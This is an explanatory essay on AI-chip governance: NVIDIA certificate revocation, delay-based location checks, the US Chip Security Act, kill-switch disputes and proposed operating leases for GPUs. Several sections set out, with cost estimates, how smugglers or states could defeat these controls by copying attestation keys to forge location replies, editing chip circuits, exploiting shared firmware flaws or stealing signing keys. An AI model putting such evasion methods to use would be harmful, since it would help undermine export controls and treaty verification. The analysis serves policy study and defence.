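Revocation worked in these cases when it came with something the owner still wanted. An Xbox owner had to connect to play against friends, and a film collector had to insert the new disc to watch the new film, so neither could avoid the revocation without giving that up or finding another key. But someone who was happy with single-player games, or with films they already owned, could ignore it indefinitely.

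How much an owner depends on the manufacturer also changes over time. Some Switch 2 cartridges contain only a key, and the console has to download the game before running it, so a ban now affects even games bought in a shop. Owners of Nintendo's older handheld, the 3DS, have become less dependent. Nintendo ended online play for nearly all 3DS games in April 2024, and since then a ban has had almost no effect on them.

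## What can be revoked on AI chips today, and what would proposed laws add?

NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a single data-centre GPU, much as Nintendo can ban a single console. Anyone who checks the GPU's attestation will then reject it, but the GPU keeps computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make companies show that the AI chips they export have not been smuggled elsewhere, but it would not switch any chips off.

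### What NVIDIA can revoke

Each H100 has its own Device Identity Key and a chain of certificates leading to NVIDIA's root. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company's certificate status service has covered H100s since July 2023 and NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs, since August 2024. The service also covers the certificates behind NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements.

The effect of a revocation depends on which certificate NVIDIA revokes.

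| Revoked certificate | What verifiers then reject |
|---|---|
| One GPU's Device Identity Certificate | That GPU |
| One NVSwitch's device certificate | That switch |
| The Model Certificate | Every GPU of that model |
| The certificate behind a list of expected measurements | Every GPU that needs that list to pass |

If someone stole the model authority's private key, the remedy would be to revoke the Model Certificate, but this would also cut off every honest owner of that model.

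A verifier has to request this information and check the response properly. The sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and does not check the response's signature. That is fine for testing the service, but a verifier that copied it could accept an old or forged "good" status.

For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores certificate statuses and expected measurements on the customer's premises. As with any stored list, the customer has to limit how old this data can get. Intel can run NVIDIA's checking software within its own attestation service, but the software still gets both kinds of data from NVIDIA.

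### A revoked GPU still computes

The status service answers queries from verifiers and sends no commands to GPUs. The owner of a revoked GPU can therefore keep using it to train or run models outside the protected mode, even though NVIDIA advises replacing it.

A GPU can fail attestation for reasons other than tampering. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently disable a faulty part of their memory, which changes the measurements in their attestations. NVIDIA warned that older drivers did not recognise this change, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation while otherwise working normally. Newer drivers fixed the problem. A government that treated every failed attestation as a sign of tampering would have wrongly accused the owners of these GPUs.

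### What governments want to know

A cloud customer uses attestation to find out whether a machine will protect the customer's data. A government might want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there, who controls it, or whether it is part of a cluster of ten chips or 10,000. If countries agreed to limit the training of large models, they would also want evidence of what the chips had been running.

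An H100's attestation identifies the GPU, its firmware and its driver, but not the GPU's location, its owner or the model it is training. Other evidence would have to establish those facts, and the chip's key would show which chip they apply to.

Location is the most pressing question because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An early proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggested that regulators could use location data to find missing chips and decide where to investigate.

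A chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check. The US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate these chips, because the signals do not get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns an answer that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. A reply after t milliseconds therefore means that the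 chip is at most

150 × t km

away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. If a valid reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and cannot be in China.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra ten milliseconds adds 1,500 km to the possible distance, so a chip that is where its owner says it is may still fail the location check if its connection is poor.

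AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* raises the possibility of chip users tampering with message speeds. Slowing a reply only makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. But a state that slowed the replies of thousands of legally located chips could create so many false alarms that investigators would struggle to find the real cases of smuggling.

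### Answering from somewhere else

A smuggler can't hide that the GPU is in Shenzhen by having an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur forward each challenge to it, because the round trip to Shenzhen delays the reply. But if the smuggler has copied the GPU's private key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the challenge itself and reply within a millisecond.

The server then receives a valid signature and accurately measures the distance to the wrong machine. The GPU never needs to go online, so nobody sees the same key in two places.

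NVIDIA's per-device keys make the attack more expensive, because the smuggler has to copy a key from every GPU. One computer can then use the copied keys to respond to attestation requests for all of them. Suppose developing the attack costs $1 million, carrying it out costs $1,000 per GPU, and a GPU sells for $10,000 more in China than the smuggler paid for it.

| GPUs smuggled | Cost of copying keys, per GPU | Profit or loss per GPU |
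|---|---|---|
| 50 | $21,000 | −$11,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $8,900 |

With these invented figures, copying keys is profitable for anyone smuggling more than about 111 GPUs. The real cost of copying a key from an H100 could be far higher, and the TEE.fail attack did not copy a key from any GPU.

People disagree about how well the chips protect these keys. ASF and GeoComply, in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, call the key in an advanced chip "unextractable", but GeoComply sells location checks. Petrie, who proposed the off-switch circuits for AI chips, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove. AI Frontiers adds that someone with enough at stake might still obtain the specialised tools needed to remove it.

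Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, assume that an adversary with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware "fingerprint" instead, and their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Telling GPUs apart is harder in a larger fleet. If one GPU in 10,000 had a fingerprint too similar to a given GPU's to distinguish, a test with a few dozen GPUs would probably miss the problem, but a fleet of 100,000 would contain about ten such GPUs. The method would also have to withstand smugglers' attempts to imitate a fingerprint.

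If NVIDIA learns that a smuggler has copied a key, it can revoke that key's certificate. The computer in Kuala Lumpur then fails its location checks, and the company that was supposed to have the GPU has to explain where it is. That could lead investigators to the smuggler, but the GPU in Shenzhen keeps working.

### CSET's assessment

CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026. The report compared ways of checking a chip's location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged delay-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It found delay-based checks more robust than inventory software, video inspections, asking owners to mail chips in for inspection, and other forms of electronic location. Delay-based checks also cost less than physical inspections and become more attractive as the number of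 chips grows.

CSET recommends a central system of delay-based checks, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It expects this system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial". But it finds that the checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

Copied keys are a particular problem for this combination because they can be used to forge replies that look perfect. A missing or slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but a forged one doesn't, so they would also have to visit some sites at random, including those whose chips always pass.

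CSET also wants one body to run the checks, keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and report any that are elsewhere. That body could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, or the chip designers, or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer has such a conflict because it could lose sales if it found that its customers were smuggling.

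If lawmakers go ahead, CSET suggests letting companies choose their own methods at first. BIS could require particular methods after a period of testing.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0. Legis1 lists 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats as backers.

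A June version of the Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary one year after it becomes law to impose the main requirement. Every covered chip or computer exported to a foreign country, or moved within one, must then have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks of whether somebody has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern". Legis1 gives a deadline of 180 days, which appears to come from the original bill.

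A chip security mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options.

| Option | How a dishonest owner could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Inspections of the site | Bring the chips back before an expected visit |
| Statements by the company | Lie |
| Location signals from the chip | Copy the chip's key |

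The Commerce Department would choose among the options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the committee's version refers only to "periodic" inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners will have time to hide the evidence.

The Chip Security Act would also require companies to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The Act therefore relies mainly on reports to officials. An exporter that wants more chips has good reason to cooperate, but a buyer who already has a smuggled GPU loses nothing when someone reports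 it.

The Act's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, said in July that senators would add the Act to their version of the bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

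On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so its requirements could still differ from those in the June version.

### Is location checking feasible?

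According to Huizenga's original bill, better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025)). *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that companies can choose inspections for sites not connected to the internet.

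The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, replies that delay-based checks have already worked in a demonstration on H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the timing works, but it doesn't show that the chip's key would survive an attack by an owner with a laboratory.

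Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that NVIDIA was more confident in private. Newsroom America's summary of the interview quotes him as saying that NVIDIA's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. This is Foster's account of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass.

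On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departs from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

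It is less clear how much the tool can do against a dishonest customer. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites. Huang (2026) said in his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

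### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch would let somebody outside the data centre disable a chip. NVIDIA's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund says it agrees, and that the Act forbids such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The clause keeps the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but does not by itself stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

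The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, which might check what a chip is running, slow it down or disable it. It warns that chip security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. That objection is stronger against a kill switch than against a location check, because a thief who copies one GPU's key can lie about that GPU, while one who steals the key to a kill switch might be able to disable every chip the switch controls.

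Suspicion of such a switch can also cost NVIDIA sales. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator questioned the company in summer 2025 about "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. The regulator said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The statement Schneier quotes includes no technical evidence, and NVIDIA's documented revocation service cannot shut down a GPU. But a buyer in China cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch, and American proposals to add a shutdown switch make the suspicion more reasonable.

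Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than the Chip Security Act. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect.

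## Could revocation constrain AI chips held by a state that refuses to cooperate?

Revoking the chips' certificates would do little by itself. The state could disconnect the chips and train models on them until the hardware wore out, much as owners of banned consoles kept playing offline. A chip that needs regular permission to run would be harder to keep using, because the state would need someone else to renew it. Researchers have proposed this for AI chips, but so far it exists only as designs.

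### What still works after the state disconnects

Other countries could have three kinds of power over the chips.

| Power | Example | After the state disconnects the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to believe them | Verifiers reject their attestations | Matters only if the state wants something from a verifier |
| Withholding what they need | No updates, spare parts, cloud services or links to other chips | Works, but slowly |
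| Making them stop | A shutdown command | Fails, because the command never arrives |
| | A permission that runs out | Works unless the state defeats the check |

A ban on spare parts would eventually shrink a large cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. But a state could take parts from broken machines, so its clusters would shrink over years, not weeks.

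O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections between chips that could limit how many work together. Such chips could also block connections to a revoked chip. However, if the state holds all the chips and keeps them offline, none receives the new revocation list, so they continue to connect to each other. A limit on cluster size that the manufacturer set in advance would still apply.

A shutdown command has the same problem because, as Petrie points out, it cannot reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. Petrie's off-switch therefore stops the chip unless it has recently received authorisation.

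### How a lease works

The proposals usually call this authorisation an operating licence. "Lease" is clearer because it implies an expiry date and avoids confusion with an export licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version from RAND, a US research organisation, with three parts: the lease, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the lease expires. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock processor features.

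Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, gives the steps in most detail.

1. An authority, such as a government regulator, writes a small file containing the chip's identifier, a lease number and an allowance of clock cycles. It signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner passes the file to the chip. If the chip is offline, the owner can request the lease by email and carry the file in.
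3. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key. It also checks that the identifier is its own and that the lease number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the lease number, so that nobody can use the same lease twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another lease.

Petrie's example lease allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed, that lasts just under seven days.

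A cycle meter does not depend on the date, so the owner gains nothing by changing a clock. But the owner can save unused leases for later. A lease with an expiry date prevents this, though the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot stop or turn back. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. Its design includes a tamper-protected clock and a power source that keeps working when the machine is off.

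Petrie's later off-switch design prevents the use of saved leases without needing a clock. Each security circuit generates a nonce, and a lease works only for that nonce. A chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power, so after a power cut every chip in the building needs a new lease to work again.

### 100,000 chips on 30-day leases

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips on 30-day leases, and the authority has staggered them so that about 3,333 come up for renewal each day. If the authority stops renewing, the chips have anywhere from 0 to 30 days left, or 15 on average. The state therefore has

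100,000 × 15 = 1.5 million chip-days

of computing left. Half the chips stop within 15 days and the last one after 30.

Llama 3's 54 days on 16,000 chips come to 864,000 chip-days. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, or about 115,000 chip-days. So the state could still complete about 13 runs like DeepSeek's, but a run like Llama 3's would be harder because the cluster keeps shrinking. With a cluster of constant size, the state could get at most 750,000 chip-days, by using 50,000 chips for 15 days.

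Both models date from 2024. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, so the leftover time would probably not produce a leading model today. It could still produce a useful one, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

Shorter leases leave the state with less use of the chips, but they make honest owners more vulnerable to accidents. The last column below shows how many of the 100,000 chips would stop if the authority's service failed for three days and each chip normally renewed on the last day of its lease.

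| Length of lease | Chip-days left after a refusal | Last chip stops after | Chips stopped by a three-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50,000 | 1 day | 100,000 |
| 7 days | 350,000 | 7 days | about 43,000 |
| 30 days | 1.5 million | 30 days | 10,000 |
| 90 days | 4.5 million | 90 days | about 3,300 |

Renewing early protects honest owners. If chips on 30-day leases renew when they have ten days left, a renewal failure of less than ten days stops none of them. But each chip then always has between 10 and 30 days left on its lease, so the state is left with 2 million chip-days instead of 1.5 million. Petrie suggests leases that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. The authority could also issue shorter leases when relations with a country worsen, although the change would take up to 30 days to reach every chip.

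### Why copying the chip's key is not enough

An attestation depends on a secret inside the chip, while a lease depends on one that the authority keeps elsewhere. The chip needs only the authority's public key to check a lease, so even a laboratory that read every bit in the chip would learn nothing that helped it sign one. An attack like TEE.fail therefore would not keep a leased chip running.

That leaves the state three ways to defeat the check.

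An attacker could edit each chip's circuits so that it ignores the lease. Petrie's design makes this laborious by using thousands of security circuits, each placed next to the logic it controls. Suppose a chip has 10,000 of them and an attacker has to disable 5,000. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the surrounding logic intact, only 0.7% of chips survive all the edits, and the attacker would ruin about 150 chips for each one unlocked. At 99.99% per edit, 61% survive. The design's strength depends heavily on how good the attacker's tools are, and nobody has tried those tools on a real chip.

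If all the chips share a programming error in the lease check, an attacker may be able to use one piece of software to skip the check on every chip. Rohlf (2024), a critic of these proposals, argues that they are worthwhile only if the cost of defeating them grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. Rohlf also expects attackers to put far more effort into defeating them than into unlocking iPhones, because they would gain more.

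If the state stole the authority's private key, it could sign its own leases. If the lease check is part of the firmware, stealing the manufacturer's signing key would work equally well, because the state could then sign firmware without the check.

The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the costs behave. Assume that a chip sells for $30,000.

| Method | One-off cost | Extra cost per chip | Average for 2,400 chips | Average for 100,000 chips |
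|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter every chip | $100 million | $40,000 | about $82,000 | $41,000 |
| Use a shared flaw | $50 million | $10 | about $21,000 | $510 |
| Steal the authority's key | $500 million | almost nothing | about $208,000 | $5,000 |

A company would not pay $41,000 to unlock a $30,000 chip, but a state might if export controls prevent it from buying another at any price. Comparing the cost of unlocking a chip with its price is therefore a reasonable way to predict whether smugglers will try, but not whether a government will.

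Some designs would destroy the chip when they detect tampering. The flexHEG memo suggests nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles that burns out the circuitry. This would make it more expensive to experiment on the chips, but a false alarm would also destroy an honest owner's chip. If each chip averaged one false alarm a century, an owner of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million.

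### Smuggled chips

The chip's attestation key still matters under a lease system, because the authority needs evidence to decide which leases to renew. How much it matters depends on who holds the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes owners who would spend little on an attack, those who would spend a lot but want to avoid detection, and those who would attack openly.

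Most smugglers want to avoid detection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. Deceiving the inspectors once was enough, and the chips then went to China.

With monthly leases, the shell company would have to apply for a new lease for every chip each month and forward it to China. If inspectors had a 5% chance each month of discovering that the chips were gone, the scheme would have a 16% chance of lasting three years. Once they found out, the authority could stop renewing the leases, and the chips would stop working within a month. Without leases, investigators could pursue the shell company, but the chips would keep working.

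If the authority renewed leases whenever a chip passed a remote location check, a smuggler who had copied the chips' attestation keys could forge the replies and keep the leases renewed until someone checked the reported location in person.

Defeating the leases themselves would be expensive for a small lot of chips. At the invented prices above, altering 2,400 chips would cost about $82,000 per chip. The danger is that a government pays for the development and gives the method to many smugglers, or that somebody finds a shared flaw and sells software that exploits it.

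### A state that leaves an agreement

Suppose a state lawfully buys 100,000 leased chips under a treaty that limits AI training, and later announces that it is leaving the treaty. It no longer cares whether anyone detects an attack on the chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a state might put thousands of technical experts to work on them. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be useless, since the state would not let inspectors in.

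The state's last chip would stop within 30 days of its departure unless the state had a way around the leases. It could develop one in secret, on a few chips that it had reported as broken, and announce its departure only when the method worked. The leases would then give other countries no warning. They would help most against a government that left suddenly and unprepared, perhaps after a change of leadership.

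The authority could normally fix a shared flaw by granting new leases only to chips with updated firmware, which CNAS counts as an advantage of leases. This fix has no effect on a state that has found the flaw and no longer asks for leases.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which chips accept new rules only if most or all member states have signed them, so that no single state could abandon the rules overnight. A state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually, but the others would have time to react. The report also warns that one state might secretly find a flaw affecting a very large number of devices. That state could then free its own chips while refusing to sign any change that would free other states' chips, and this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

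The report also models whether leaving would be worthwhile. Suppose a state values the existing balance of power at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5, and has a 75% chance of winning if it leaves first. If both losing and a catastrophe count as 0, and the race has a probability x of ending in catastrophe, leaving is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − x) = 1.125 × (1 − x)

Leaving is worth more than 1 only if x is below about 11%. If leases slowed the leaving state enough to reduce its chance of winning to 60%, leaving would be worth at most 0.9, and staying would be better even with no risk of catastrophe. So leases might help sustain an agreement even if they delayed a determined state by only a few months. The numbers are very rough, and a government that was afraid enough of losing might leave anyway.

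Leases also don't restrict models the state has already trained. The state could run them on other chips unless the agreement had required developers to encrypt each model so that only approved chips could use it. The flexHEG memo also describes this idea.

### A state that pretends to comply

Leases give the least protection when the authority does not know anything is wrong. Suppose the state copies the attestation keys of 2,000 chips and moves the chips to a secret site. Using the copied keys, ordinary computers sign reports that the chips are still in their registered data centre, doing permitted work. The authority believes the reports and keeps renewing the leases, which the state carries to the secret site.

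*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a cruder deception, in which a government hides some chips and says they were lost. Leases deal with this well, because the owner needs no new leases for chips that really are lost, and hidden chips soon stop working without new ones. But chips whose keys the state has copied do not appear to be missing.

The remaining way to catch the state is to send inspectors to check whether the registered chips are present and whether anyone has opened their enclosures. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing or altered and inspectors examined 200 at random, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 were missing or altered, the chance would fall to 18%, but 100 chips could not do very much. These figures assume that the inspectors choose the chips themselves and can recognise a well-repaired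 enclosure.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for this standard. Ansari wants chips that show when someone has tampered with them, rather than tamper-proof chips, backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Petrie and Aarne similarly say that it is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for most states. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent because it made violations less worthwhile without perfect verification. The precedent is not reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

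A state might also help design or manufacture the chips it later has to prove it is not misusing. Petrie and Aarne worry that it could, for instance, make an enclosure slightly vulnerable to a particular laser, and that reviewers would struggle to find the weakness.

### Would anyone buy a leased chip?

Buyers will prefer a chip that no foreign authority can stop. Rohlf argues that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism, an adversary will use the ones that don't. In 2024 Rohlf noted that China had signalled plans for 18 or more new semiconductor projects, and Huawei already makes chips that compete with NVIDIA's. CNAS similarly warns that ordinary export controls give foreign companies a reason to remove American suppliers from their products.

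The usual reply is that a leased chip could be the best one some buyers can get. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell leased chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. CNAS recommends promising chip companies access to certain markets if they add the security features. A company in a country with no good alternative might accept leased chips on these terms. The argument is less convincing for a government that expects a confrontation, because such a government would buy leased chips for everyday use and keep a reserve of others.

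The offer also becomes less attractive as rival chips improve. Ansari warns that developing and deploying these mechanisms may take about as long as the period in which a few companies control advanced chip manufacturing.

### Who would control the leases?

An authority that can stop dangerous training can also stop a political opponent's company or extort concessions from an ally. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice calls. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues think plans for AI chips will meet the same suspicion unless the designers build in strong protection against abuse.

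One protection is to require signatures from several countries or organisations. With five members, the rule determines who has power over whom.

| Signatures a lease needs | Members who must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a lease needs all five signatures, any member can stop anybody's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers deliberately setting up such a mutual veto, which a country falling behind could use to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A single friendly member can keep a cheating state's chips running if a lease needs only one signature. Requiring three of five is a compromise, but its fairness depends on who the five members are.

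The same report mentions a narrower mechanism, in which a chip works only if it is close enough to an approved server. Whoever runs the servers can then cut off a region but cannot single out one company within it. The chip would need regular contact with the server, so the mechanism would not suit an isolated data centre.

The signing keys would also be an obvious target for spies. If the authority's public key is built into the chip's circuitry, as in Petrie's off-switch, nobody can replace it after the signing key is stolen. If the public key is in firmware, the authority can replace it with an update, but the state that stole the signing key will not install that update.

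An attacker might prefer to destroy the keys. If the authority could no longer sign, every leased chip in the world would stop within one lease period, including those that run hospitals and banks. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, though each backup must also be guarded. The middle column of the table applies here too, because destroying three members' keys would be enough to prevent signing under the three-of-five rule, and destroying one member's would be enough under the five-of-five rule.

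The signature algorithm could also fail, for instance if someone built a large enough quantum computer. Petrie suggests including some security circuits that use no cryptography. Each would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority and require 50 of them, chosen at random, about once a month. After five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which would take around a year at one guess a second. But this puts a secret back into the chip, where a laboratory might read it.

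### Chips already in use

A lease cannot stop a chip that does not check for one. O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers are producing chips without these mechanisms in growing numbers, so each year of delay adds to the stock of chips that leases cannot control.

A firmware update could add leases to some existing chips. From NVIDIA's public description of the H100, Petrie concludes that it probably has the necessary features, including protection against a return to older firmware. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six. One constraint is the number of spare fuses for recording used leases, which may be only in the tens or hundreds. With 60 spare fuses, monthly leases would last five years, but weekly ones only 14 months. (A chip that asks for a fresh lease each time it starts would not need the fuses.)

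The owner has to install the update, however. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, which should persuade most companies. But a state that already expects to break with its suppliers has strong reason not to install it.

New hardware would take longer. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could develop the necessary protections in 18 months to four years. The flexHEG memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation, which many lease designs need, as plausible but without a working prototype.

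Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the older chips would become obsolete for that purpose between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

That estimate assumes that the total supply of chips keeps growing quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite a growth rate of 2.3 times a year for NVIDIA's installed computing power. If all new chips had leases, chips without leases would make up 43% of that computing power after one year and 8% after three. But if a state could no longer buy new chips, most of its chips would still be old, unleased ones, and it would maintain them carefully.
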